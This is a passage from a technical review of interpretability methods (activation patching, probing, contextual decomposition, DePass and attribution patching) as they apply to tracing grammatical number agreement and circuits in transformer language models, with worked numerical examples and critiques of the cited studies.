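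A simpler explanation is that a single mechanism could produce both patterns because of how transformers are designed. In the last layer, a position's activations affect only the word predicted from that position, because no attention heads remain to carry information elsewhere. If the verb comes later in the sentence, the effect of changing neurons at the subject must therefore fall to zero by the last layer. If the verb comes right after the subject, the model predicts it from the subject's position, so changes in the top layers still affect the prediction.

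The same reasoning may apply to XLNet, another transformer in the study, which showed the pattern of separated subjects and verbs in every structure. The paper suggests that this is because XLNet learned from text in many different word orders. But XLNet also predicts a word from a placeholder position rather than from the preceding word, so information about number would have to move between positions even when the subject and verb are adjacent.

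In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest single-neuron effects were smaller and more layers contributed. Testing neurons one at a time is therefore likely to become less informative as models grow, regardless of how much compute it takes.

### Testing attention heads in 29 languages

The GPT-2 study found no consistent results for attention heads. This seems odd, since only attention can move information about number from one position to another. The researchers compare this finding with earlier work on attention weights, which determine how much a head copies from each position. Replacing "key" with "keys" may barely change those weights while completely changing the information the head copies.

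Gidi and colleagues patch the output of each head, which includes what it copies, between prompts that differ only in the pronoun. They use six models from five families and 50 prompts for each contrast of person or number.

They use two scores. Minimal-pair recovery is the same fraction as the sufficiency score defined earlier. Target-logit recovery is the rise in the logit of the correct ending. This second score also works for Chinese, where the verb does not change, but a head that raises both endings equally still gets a positive score.

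To compare two languages, they correlate the scores of all heads in a model for one language with the scores for the other. Scores were clearly similar among languages that mark agreement on the verb, and more so under minimal-pair recovery than under target-logit recovery. Languages without such marking had scores less similar to those of the agreeing languages. English was most similar to the agreeing languages in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending. Heads that ranked in the top 20 for both languages of a pair also tended to distribute their attention similarly.

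The main comparison ignores the sign of each score, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as shared. The similarity in attention makes this less of a concern but does not rule it out, because two heads can attend to the same word and have opposite effects.

A researcher can also choose a position by reasoning about the behaviour instead of searching. *Copying Before Suppression* found that patching the attractor, the obvious choice, had an effect of only about +0.02 throughout training. In the paper's main task, which is to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, a similar patch at the repeated name had a large effect that reversed during training. In Pythia-160M, it improved the score by 0.95 early in training and lowered it by 4.12 at the end.

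The two tasks use different scores, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. Still, the agreement result is far from what one would expect from the LSTM, in which blocking the second noun's path raised accuracy on SP sentences by 20 points. One possible reason is that in a transformer, unlike an LSTM, the attractor's number stays at the attractor's own position unless a head copies it.

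### Comparing activations between sentences

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find brain areas that respond to faces by comparing activity for faces with activity for other objects. Similarly, the paper compares activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit here is again one dimension of a layer's output.

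The sentences come from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, the researchers take the absolute values of the activations at the last token and run a t-test on each unit to see whether it is more active for the grammatical sentences. They keep the 1% of units with the highest scores. The units selected from two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%.

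Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The drop varied widely between models, with Gemma losing 20.91 points, Mistral 12.72 and DeepSeek only 0.76. In DeepSeek, the comparison therefore found units that respond to grammar, but there is little evidence that the model needs them.

Different kinds of agreement shared units. The units for subject-verb agreement overlapped by 23.17% with those for other kinds of agreement, such as "this book" versus "these book", and by only 6.78% with units for phenomena other than agreement. However, when Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped nouns or verbs to change a sentence's meaning without breaking any grammatical rule, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words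 of any kind.

In Gemma, the units for agreement in English also overlapped with those for Russian (about 10%) and Chinese (about 2%). Among 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement (rank correlation 0.46).

This method selects a different kind of unit from the number units in the LSTM. Suppose a unit is +2 after every plural subject and −2 after every singular one, and keeps that value until the end of the sentence. It would be ideal for choosing the verb, but the comparison will not select it, because "The keys are old" and "The keys is old" have the same subject and so give the unit the same value. The method favours units that respond to a match or mismatch after the model has read the verb. It can help explain how models detect errors, but it is a poor guide to the components that carry number to the verb.

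### Editing linear encodings in BERT

Besides locating number, a probe provides a direction in activation space, its weight vector. A researcher can remove or reverse an activation's component along that direction.

Removing one direction is usually not enough to remove a property, because a second probe can often still predict the property from what remains. Iterative null space projection trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from every activation, trains another classifier on the result, and repeats. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) used eight such directions in BERT, which predicts masked words.

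They edited whether BERT treats a word as part of a relative clause, rather than number itself, and used agreement to measure the result. In "The skater the officers love [blank] happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause and should agree with "skater". If BERT wrongly treats the verb as inside the clause, it should favor one that agrees with "officers".

The edit splits the activation at the masked verb into its components along the eight directions and a remainder. It then makes all eight components positive to move the verb into the clause, or all negative to place it firmly outside. In both cases it multiplies their size by four and leaves the remainder unchanged. If two of the components are 0.5 and −0.2, the positive version changes them to 2.0 and 0.8, and the negative version to −2.0 and −0.8.

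The researchers trained the classifiers only on past-tense sentences, where English verbs other than "was" and "were" have the same form for singular and plural. This makes the edit less likely to change number directly. They then compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" for 1,750 sentences of each type.

Classifiers could detect whether a word was in a relative clause from every layer of BERT, but the edits changed agreement in the way grammar predicts only in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about behaviour from probes alone. In BERT-base, directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on other kinds.

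The factor of four raises the earlier concern about activations that the model never produces. However, the results were similar with other factors, so they are less likely to depend on this particular one.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that removing number from BERT's activations made it worse at agreement, so BERT relies on a linear encoding of number. They also found that BERT uses separate encodings for nouns and verbs. An edit that removes number from nouns may therefore leave number intact in the vector at the verb.

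The position where an edit works depends on the layer. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) manipulated BERT's encoding of subject number and found predictable changes in its choice of verb form. The encoding is at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In the middle layers it is spread over several positions, especially when the sentence has more than one cue to the subject's number. Editing one position in these layers could therefore have little effect even though BERT uses the subject's number there.

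*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares ways of choosing a direction by measuring how much an intervention along each direction changes the model's output. It uses minimal pairs for a range of grammatical phenomena and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Distributed alignment search did better than the other methods, including linear probes. This is not surprising, since the search trains its direction to change the output, while a probe is trained without using the output. For the same reason, the search is more likely to find a direction that works through a normally inactive pathway, as Liu and Chen's tests showed.

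### Readable information that the model may not use

A probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's output. In the earlier example of an activation made up of two numbers, a probe could use the first number to identify perfectly whether the subject is singular or plural, although the rest of the model doesn't use that number.

Errors can provide evidence that a network encodes information it does not use successfully. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a network to restore missing suffixes in Basque, then probed its state for information such as whether a word is grammatically connected to the nearest verb. The state largely contained the information needed for the right suffix even when the network predicted a wrong one.

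Interventions provide stronger evidence. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". Each closing bracket must match the most recent still-open bracket, so the correct answer is always known, just as the subject determines the verb's number in agreement. The models were right at least 98.2% of the time on pairs of brackets 10 or more positions apart.

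The researchers looked in the activations for the number of brackets still open (depth), how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure (distance), and which bracket the model has to close next. A probe predicted the bracket to close next with perfect accuracy. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance.

Removing the direction for depth did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. For distance, the researchers removed direction sets of different sizes and compared them with random sets. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

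| Directions removed (of 64) | Chosen by the distance probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| 16 | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| 32 | −45.8 | −75.1 |

The directions the probe chose mattered less than random ones. By contrast, preventing the second layer's head from attending to the bracket the model had to close lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

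The paper concludes that the models depend on this attention connection rather than on the readable directions, but one of its experiments complicates that conclusion. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing their key vectors with a query vector at the current position. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the head's attention to the correct bracket dropped by between 0.78 and 0.89, from nearly 1. The model apparently does use these directions to allocate attention, although without a comparison against random directions it is hard to say how specific the effect is.

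The two results are compatible if the model has finished using the information by the time the first edit takes effect. The probes read the final layer. An edit after that layer's attention step can't affect which tokens the head attended to. It tests only whether the remaining computation still depends on the information. Information that is readable but seems unused may therefore have been used earlier, and an edit at one point can't show whether it was used earlier or never used.

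Comparing the size of the two effects is also not quite fair, because blocking a connection stops everything it would have carried, while removing a direction takes away only the part of a property that the probe found. For example, the model clearly needs the identity of the bracket to be closed, but removing the probe's direction for it from the activations did far less damage than blocking the connection.

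To test the same ideas on agreement, the researchers trained models of the same design on artificial sentences. Each sentence had one subject, up to three prepositional phrases with randomly singular or plural nouns, and a final token where the model had to give the verb's number. Four models with different random starting points reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy, however many phrases the sentence had. As with the SP and PS sentences, this accuracy rules out the possibility that the models copied the nearest noun's number, but may not rule out that they copied the first noun's.

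A probe for the subject's number was at least 99% accurate, including on sentences unlike those it was trained on. Blocking the second layer's connection from the verb position to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, in three of the four models. In the fourth, some information about the subject's number reached the verb position through the first layer, and accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers blocked the connection in both layers. Number can therefore reach the verb position by different routes in equally accurate models, so testing one layer in one model could miss the route used in another.

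Activation patching fully restored the right answer when the researchers replaced the state at the verb position after the second layer's attention step, but not at all when they replaced it at the input. Full recovery is guaranteed, as the paper notes for the bracket models, because everything after that step depends only on the replaced state. The failure at the input is also expected because the token there is the same whether the subject is singular or plural.

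Sharma and colleagues say that the agreement models show the same gap between the information that can be read from a model and the information it uses. Their experiments show the route that number takes through the models, but they do not test this claim for number, because the paper includes no result for removing the number direction. Number is also the one property that these models have to use. Testing whether they use the encoding that the probe found would require removing it at the subject's position before the second layer's attention step and checking whether the verb changes.

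## Contextual decomposition in transformers

Contextual decomposition began as a way to score the words that an LSTM reads. Hsu and colleagues adapted it to transformers in a method called CD-T. In CD-T, the chosen source can be any activation inside the network, such as the output of an attention head, so a researcher can score how much one head contributes to another head or to the prediction. Hsu and colleagues use these scores to search for circuits.

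### Splitting the output of a head

When the source is a word, the inside part β starts as the vector that the network looks up for that word. When the source is a head, the researcher has to decide which portion of its output counts as signal. Hsu and colleagues usually take the deviation from the head's average output μ:

β = a(x) − μ

γ = μ

Here a(x) is the head's output on the input x. The head in the earlier example outputs 1 after a singular subject and 5 after a plural one. Its average over a balanced set is 3, so β is −2 for the singular subject and 2 for the plural one. As with mean ablation, an unbalanced set would hide part of this signal.

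### The rules for attention and MLP layers

An attention head scores each position it can read by comparing that position's key vector with the query vector at the current position. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. Each position also has a value vector, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values.

Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the vectors in the residual stream. CD-T splits them with the rule from Singh and colleagues, which shares a layer's bias between β and γ in proportion to their sizes. It then computes the inside part of each later step from inside parts alone (d is the length of the key vector):

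β_score = β_key · β_query / √d

β_weight = softmax(β_score)

β_out = sum over positions of β_weight × β_value

At each step γ is the true value minus β, so the two always sum to the true value. Any term that depends on both parts goes to γ. Suppose a key is 2 and comes entirely from the source, while the query is 4, of which the source supplies 1. Ignoring the division by √d, the score is 4 × 2 = 8, and β gets only 1 × 2 = 2. After the weighted sum, the head's output passes through one more linear layer, which CD-T splits like the others.

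The softmax causes the same kind of problem as the sigmoid gates of the LSTM, which are half open when they receive no input. The softmax of a row of zeros is a row of equal weights. So if the source supplies none of the query, all the inside scores are 0 and the inside weights are uniform, whatever the head actually attends to. In "The keys to the cabinet", the head at "cabinet" can attend to five positions, and each gets an inside weight of 0.2.

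Hsu and colleagues give no formula for the nonlinear function in an MLP layer, only the general principle that the terms depending only on β form the new β and all the others form the new γ. For examples they refer to earlier papers, which use different methods. Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which the inputs arrive, while Singh and colleagues apply the ReLU to the inside part alone. The general principle fits the second approach better, and CD-T also handles the softmax that way.

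The appendix adds a correction to keep the method numerically stable over many layers. Wherever β and γ have opposite signs in a coordinate, CD-T sets one of them to zero and the other to their sum. This is awkward for agreement, because an attractor tends to produce opposite signs. Suppose "keys" contributes β = 3 to a coordinate that favours "are", and the rest of the sentence, mainly "cabinet", contributes γ = −1. The paper does not specify which part becomes zero, but if it is the smaller one, β becomes 2 and γ becomes 0. The total is still right, but the decomposition no longer shows that "cabinet" contributed negatively.

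### Searching for a circuit

The search starts at the model's output and works backwards through the layers.

1. Take the output as the target. For every head, split its activation into deviation and mean, carry both parts forward to the target, and compute the task's own measure on β. For agreement this could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
2. Add the heads with the highest scores to the circuit.
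3. Ablate all the heads outside the circuit and measure how well the model still does the task. Drop any head whose removal improves the result, and repeat until no head qualifies.
4. Stop if the circuit performs about as well as the full model, or no better than it did in the previous round.
5. Otherwise, make the selected heads the new targets and score the heads upstream of them.

From the second round on, the targets are vectors inside the network, and the task's measure does not apply to them. The search then uses the relative size of the two parts at the targets T:

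R(s, T) = sum over t in T of ‖β_t‖₁ / ‖γ_t‖₁

The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute values. If β at a target is (2, −1) and γ is (4, 2), the source scores 3/6 = 0.5. It would also score 0.5 if β were (−2, 1), which has the opposite effect. Because typical scores differ between layers, the search divides each score by the average in its layer.

Steps 3 and 4 are interventions, so CD-T's attribution only decides which heads to test. Pruning can remove a head that scored too high, but the search never tests heads that scored too low, so it misses them.

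One decomposition takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and often less, because it can reuse everything computed before the source. Scoring each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small therefore takes up to about 144 passes per example in each round, about as much compute as ablating each head once.

### Tests against hand-found circuits

Hsu and colleagues tested the search on three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out circuits by hand.

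- **Indirect objects.** This is the task from the study of backup heads, in which GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than.** GPT-2 small continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Docstrings.** A small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next variable.

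They compared CD-T with two other search methods. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) patches the model's connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference, although here they applied it to whole heads. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of such patches.

CD-T's scores agreed well with the hand-found circuits, with an average ROC AUC of 97%. ROC AUC is the probability that a head in the hand-found circuit ranks above a head outside it. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC often took hours and agreed no better on any task. Edge attribution patching was about as fast as CD-T and did slightly worse on two of the three tasks. Small differences between methods may not mean much, because the baselines are unstable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC returns noticeably different circuits when the order in which it visits heads within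 a layer changes, and that the results of edge attribution patching vary with the names in the sentences.

CD-T was especially good at finding heads that work against the right answer and heads that serve as backups. The unsigned score helps find the first kind because it ranks a strong negative contribution as high as a strong positive one.

The final circuits contained 0.4% of the nodes for indirect objects, 5.5% for greater-than and 31.3% for docstrings. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a node is one head at one position in the sentence for indirect objects but a whole head for the other two tasks. A head can therefore be in the indirect-object circuit only at "to", for example. Splitting heads by position would be useful for agreement, where a head might carry the subject's number only at the word before the verb.

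A CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random ones contained up to about 60% of the model's nodes (80% for docstrings). The abstract describes these circuits as "80% more faithful than random circuits", but the test measured the share of random circuits they outperformed, and the paper doesn't report how much more faithful they were.

In another test, the researchers added heads in order of importance until the circuit matched the full model. CD-T needed fewer heads than edge attribution patching on all three tasks. The researchers left ACDC out of this test because it was too slow, so the abstract's claim that CD-T needs fewer nodes than "the baselines" applies to only one of the two baselines. Circuits found by hand were more faithful than circuits of the same size found by either automatic method.

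For two of the tasks the paper also reports how often the circuits are right.

| Task | Circuit | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Full model | 0.817 | 99.2% |
| Greater-than | Hand-found heads | 0.768 | 98.9% |
| Greater-than | CD-T heads | 0.761 | 98.1% |
| Docstrings | Full model | 3.661 | 100% |
| Docstrings | Hand-found heads, first version | 2.884 | 54% |
| Docstrings | Hand-found heads, extended version | 3.524 | 66% |
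| Docstrings | CD-T heads | 3.235 | 57% |

The CD-T circuit for docstrings keeps 88% of the full model's logit difference but answers only 57% of the examples correctly. The full model answers all of them correctly because the researchers kept only the examples it solves. The average logit difference can stay high while many individual answers change, so a circuit for agreement should also be tested for accuracy, preferably on the attractor sentences separately.

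The docstring circuit found by CD-T has only five of the eight heads in the first hand-found version, but it also has all three heads that the original researchers later added to improve their circuit. This suggests that CD-T found real parts of the circuit that the first manual analysis missed.

For a model with every head ablated, the paper reports a score of −2.095 on the greater-than task. This is an error, because the score is a difference between two probabilities and can't fall below −1. The same number appears for the docstring task, so it may have been copied from one table to the other. Calculating faithfulness requires this baseline, so it can't be done reliably from the published table.

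Hsu and colleagues name several limits. They searched only for attention heads and left all the MLP layers in place. This is a serious gap for agreement, because MLP neurons may construct or read the grammatical number that heads carry, and this search would miss them. The score ignores the direction of a contribution, so a head that copies the number of "cabinet" can rank as high as one that copies the number of "keys". The researchers also had to tune some settings, including how many heads to select in each round. None of their three tasks involves number agreement.

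### Later tests of CD-T

An outside test of CD-T gave less favourable results. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe a software library with its own implementation of CD-T. They ran six search methods on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, with each circuit set to keep 70% of the model's components. They measured faithfulness by replacing everything outside the circuit, once with values from altered sentences and once with zeros. They also counted how many of the 15 heads found by hand were among each method's 15 highest-ranked components.

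| Method | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Hand-found heads recovered | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% | 25 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% | 66 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% | 3,322 |

CD-T was the fastest and its circuit was faithful, but it recovered none of the hand-found heads. This does not contradict the 97% that Hsu and colleagues report, because Seth and colleagues ranked MLP layers alongside heads. Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components were MLP layers, and the other three were heads outside the hand-found circuit. The original result may therefore depend partly on leaving MLPs out of the ranking. ACDC scored low because the test fixed the size of its circuits, which normally varies.

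High faithfulness is also easier to reach with 70% of the model than with the small circuits that Hsu and colleagues found. The experiment used a single random seed. The library's built-in tasks include subject-verb agreement, but the paper reports no result for it.

Seth and colleagues also used the scores to decide which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove. On yes/no questions, the model then kept 50.2% of its original accuracy with CD-T's ranking, 51.9% with a random one and 86.6% with edge attribution patching. The library approximates two features of Llama, its position encoding and its gated MLPs, so CD-T's poor result may be due to the implementation. Or it may be due to the difference between explaining one behaviour and deciding which parts a model doesn't need.

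Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, changed CD-T in two ways to use it on natural text. Ordinary sentences have no obvious counterpart with the names or years swapped, so they computed each head's average over equal numbers of examples with each label. They also replaced the unsigned score with a signed one:

R(s, t) = β_t · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the direction in activation space that raises the logit of the correct label relative to the other labels. For agreement, it would be the output vector of "are" minus that of "is". A head that pushes towards "are" then gets a positive score, and a head that pushes towards "is" gets a negative one.

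The researchers tested this on sentiment classification in Indonesian. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit had about 63 of the 512 heads. Replacing all the other heads with their averages left 81% of the model's accuracy, compared with 43% when the researchers instead kept the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. Replacing the circuit's heads lowered accuracy by 53%, compared with 14% for the random heads. In the 3B model, the drops were 54% and 4%. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, replacing the circuit's heads still lowered performance the most, but the circuit alone preserved less of the model's performance.

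So the modified score finds heads that matter, even without templated sentences, but these may not be the best heads to train. Nur'aini and colleagues fine-tuned the circuit's heads and the model's normalisation layers, which rescale its activations, on sentiment in four related languages. Average accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 53.6% when they trained random heads from outside the circuit instead.

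The signed score has its own weakness when applied to agreement. It measures a contribution along the output layer's "are" minus "is" direction, but a model may encode the number of a noun differently from the number of a verb, as BERT does. An early head could pass on the number of "keys" in a form with no component along that direction, and it would score zero even though the choice of verb depends on that head.

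### Decomposing with frozen attention

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also carries the parts of an activation forward through a transformer, but it fixes every attention weight and MLP neuron activation at its value from the original run. It can track many parts at once, such as one for each input word.

In an attention head, each part passes through the same weights as the whole vector. Transformers also rescale the vector at each position according to its size, and DePass applies the whole vector's scaling factor to every part. With the weights and scaling factors fixed, these steps only multiply and add, so their outputs can be divided among the parts without any further choices.

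One attention head is enough to show how this differs from CD-T. Suppose the head attends to two positions with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The value at the first position is 2 and comes entirely from the source. The value at the second is −1 and comes from elsewhere. The source supplies none of the query. The output is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8

DePass uses the real weights and gives the source 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the rest 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. In CD-T, the inside part of the query is zero, so the inside weights are uniform. The source therefore gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the rest gets 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Both splits add up to exactly 0.8. With the sign correction, CD-T would give the source 0.8 and the rest 0.

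An intervention can change the output by an amount that neither method predicts. Suppose the head attends more to the first position only because of what the source contributed to that position's key. Deleting the source then removes the value of 2 and also makes the attention weights equal, so the output falls by 1.3, to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5.

The difference between the two methods can be much larger than 0.2. In the earlier example of a head that reads five positions from "cabinet", suppose the value at "keys" is 2 and the other words always add 1.0 to the output. If the head gives "keys" a weight of 0.9, its output is 2.8, and DePass credits "keys" with 1.8. If the weight is 0.01, the output is 1.02, and DePass credits "keys" with 0.02. CD-T credits "keys" with 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in both cases.

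CD-T's ratio of β to γ even ranks the wrong head higher here, with 0.4/2.4 = 0.17 for the head that reads the subject and 0.4/0.62 = 0.65 for the head that nearly ignores it. The problem arises only when the source contributes little or nothing to the query, and the good results on the three tasks suggest that it doesn't ruin the ranking in general. But this may well happen with a head that reads number from the subject's position, because the position before the verb has no information about the subject until a head copies it there.

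Like the rule that Jumelet and colleagues chose for LSTM gates, DePass attributes content to its source even when other words control how much of it gets through. Both therefore give those other words no credit for that control. If "cabinet" supplies the query that makes a head attend to "keys", DePass attributes none of that effect to "cabinet", although changing "cabinet" might make the head attend elsewhere.

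The MLP layers still require a choice. DePass divides each neuron's output among the parts with a softmax over what each part adds to the neuron's input:

share of part m = exp(aₘ) / (sum over all parts of exp(a))

This rule can give positive credit to parts that lower a neuron's output. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 2 from "keys" and −1 from "cabinet", so its output is 1. "Keys" gets 0.95 of the output and "cabinet", the attractor, gets 0.05, even though the output would be 2 without "cabinet". Parts that add nothing also receive credit, because exp(0) is 1. If "keys" adds 1 to a neuron's input and the other four words add 0, "keys" gets 40% of the output and the other four share 60%.

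Hong and colleagues chose the softmax because it worked better in tests than two linear rules. On factual questions, they masked the 10% of input tokens with the highest scores and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. With Llama-2-7B, the change was 80.8% for the softmax, and 64.8% and 59.4% for the linear rules. They also found that zeroing the heads and neurons with the highest DePass scores reduced accuracy more than zeroing those ranked highest by the other methods they tried, including one based on gradients.

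### Tracing misinformation to words

Hong and colleagues also used DePass to find misleading words in a prompt. They put a false statement before a question, then used probes that detect untruthful content in the model's activations. An earlier method, TACS, removes the tokens that the probes flag. The DePass version traces the activations at those tokens back to the input tokens that contributed most to the probes' result, and removes the same number of these input tokens instead. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

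| Model and questions | No added statement | False statement | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 66.10 | 33.05 | 43.57 | 46.51 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.23 | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

DePass did better than TACS in all six models on CounterFact, a set of factual questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it did better in the four Llama models but worse in both Qwen2 models.

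The gains on CounterFact are good evidence that tracing activations back to the input helps, because they are large and both methods start from the same probes and remove the same number of tokens. They are weaker evidence for DePass's particular rules, because the test depends only on which words rank highest, and many attribution rules could rank the words of a false statement highest.

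## Gradient and relevance scores as estimates of an intervention's effect

Testing every neuron of Pythia-1b at one position in 400 sentences by activation patching takes about 52 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all these results from gradients. Each score is a prediction about one intervention, whereas a share from contextual decomposition depends on a convention. A researcher can carry out the intervention and measure the prediction's error.

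### A straight-line estimate

Suppose a component has activation n on the original sentence and n′ on the other half of the minimal pair. Let L be the agreement gap, or whatever else the researcher wants to measure. Activation patching measures

effect = L(n′) − L(n)

Attribution patching treats L as a straight line with the slope it has at n, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

effect ≈ (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

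If the activation is a vector, attribution patching multiplies each entry's change by its gradient and sums the products. One forward pass on each sentence gives n and n′, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, credit the method to Neel Nanda. They note that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Testing them all takes one forward pass per activation with activation patching, but only three passes in total with attribution patching.

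The estimate is exact when the metric is linear in the activation. The head in the earlier example outputs 1 after a singular subject and 5 after a plural one, and the gap is 6 minus twice its output. The slope is −2 everywhere, so the estimated effect of patching in the plural value is (5 − 1) × (−2) = −8. The measured gap also falls by 8, from 4 to −4.

The estimate fails when the slope at n differs greatly from the slope along the rest of the curve. Suppose the metric is tanh(n) and the patch changes n from 3 to 0. The true effect is tanh(0) − tanh(3) = −0.995. But the curve is almost flat at 3, where its slope is 1 − tanh²(3) = 0.0099, so the estimate is −3 × 0.0099 = −0.03, and a component that produces the whole output appears to have almost no effect. If the patch instead changes n from 0 to 3, the slope at the start is 1 and the estimate is 3, about three times the true effect.

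One could instead hold the ratio of output to input fixed. At n = 3 this ratio is tanh(3)/3 = 0.332, which gives −3 × 0.332 = −0.995 for a patch to zero. This is exactly right, as it is for any patch to zero, because tanh(0) is 0. But for a patch from 3 to 1, the ratio gives −2 × 0.332 = −0.66, nearly three times the true effect of −0.23. The gradient gives −0.02, which misses most of the effect but has only about half the ratio's error. This matters for minimal pairs, because the value patched in is rarely zero.

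### Averaging the slope

Integrated gradients, which Lu and colleagues applied to the subject's word vector, also works on a component. It replaces the slope at n with the average slope between n and n′. For the patch from 3 to 0, the slopes at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0.027, 0.181 and 0.786. Their average is 0.331, which gives an estimate of −0.994. The estimate converges to the true effect as the number of points increases.

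The disadvantage is that the method needs a lot of compute, because it must move each component alone, in a separate series of runs, to estimate its effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put this at about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of models with 8 billion parameters or more, with ten points per head. Activation patching needs less compute, since patching one head on one sentence takes a single forward pass.

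A version that needs less compute moves the whole input in steps from one sentence to the other and takes the gradients of all components at each step. Ten steps need ten backward passes, regardless of the number of components. But the other components' activations change too, so the result no longer converges to the effect of patching one component alone.

Researchers often use this version to score connections rather than components. A component's score doesn't show which later parts of the network respond to it. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), multiplies the change in the sending component by the gradient at the input h of the receiving one:

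edge effect ≈ (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂h

Suppose the head above, whose output changes by 4, feeds both an MLP layer and the model's final output. If the gap has a slope of −1.5 at the MLP's input and −0.5 at the final output, the two connections have scores of −6 and −2, which add up to the head's own score of −8. EAP-IG is the same method with gradients averaged over several steps.

### Repairing the gradient in attention

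Kramár and colleagues propose AtP\*, which changes attribution patching to deal with two kinds of component that it misses. The first kind is missed when a softmax is saturated, as in the tanh example. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and its score for "keys" is 6 higher than its score for the other position. The attention weight on "keys" is 0.998, and the slope there is only 0.0025. If a patched query reduces the difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.498, but the gradient estimate of that change is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015.

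AtP\* therefore computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second kind of miss comes from cancellation. Suppose a component raises the gap by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by only 11%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

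To prevent this, AtP\* runs a backward pass for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the later layer in the example, the estimate becomes 1.00. In a model with ten layers, the averaged score would be about 0.11. This puts the component back on a shortlist, but the score no longer estimates the total effect, and the repeated backward passes add noticeable computation.

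Kramár and colleagues found that plain attribution patching beat every other fast method they tried and that AtP\* did better still. In their Pythia-12B attention example, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. They use the scores to choose the order in which to do the actual patching. This removes false positives but not false negatives, so they also patch random subsets of the low-scoring components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

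### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older family of methods that passes credit backwards from the output, layer by layer, keeping the total the same. RelP computes the coefficients with an ordinary backward pass that treats certain quantities as constants, so it needs the same three passes as attribution patching.

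- **Normalisation.** RelP treats the factor that rescales the vector at each position as a constant, although patching a component would change it.
- **Activation functions.** The GELU function in many MLP layers equals x times a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP holds the factor fixed. This is the ratio rule from the tanh example.
- **Attention.** The rule holds the attention weights fixed, as DePass does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this rule but did not use it in their experiments.
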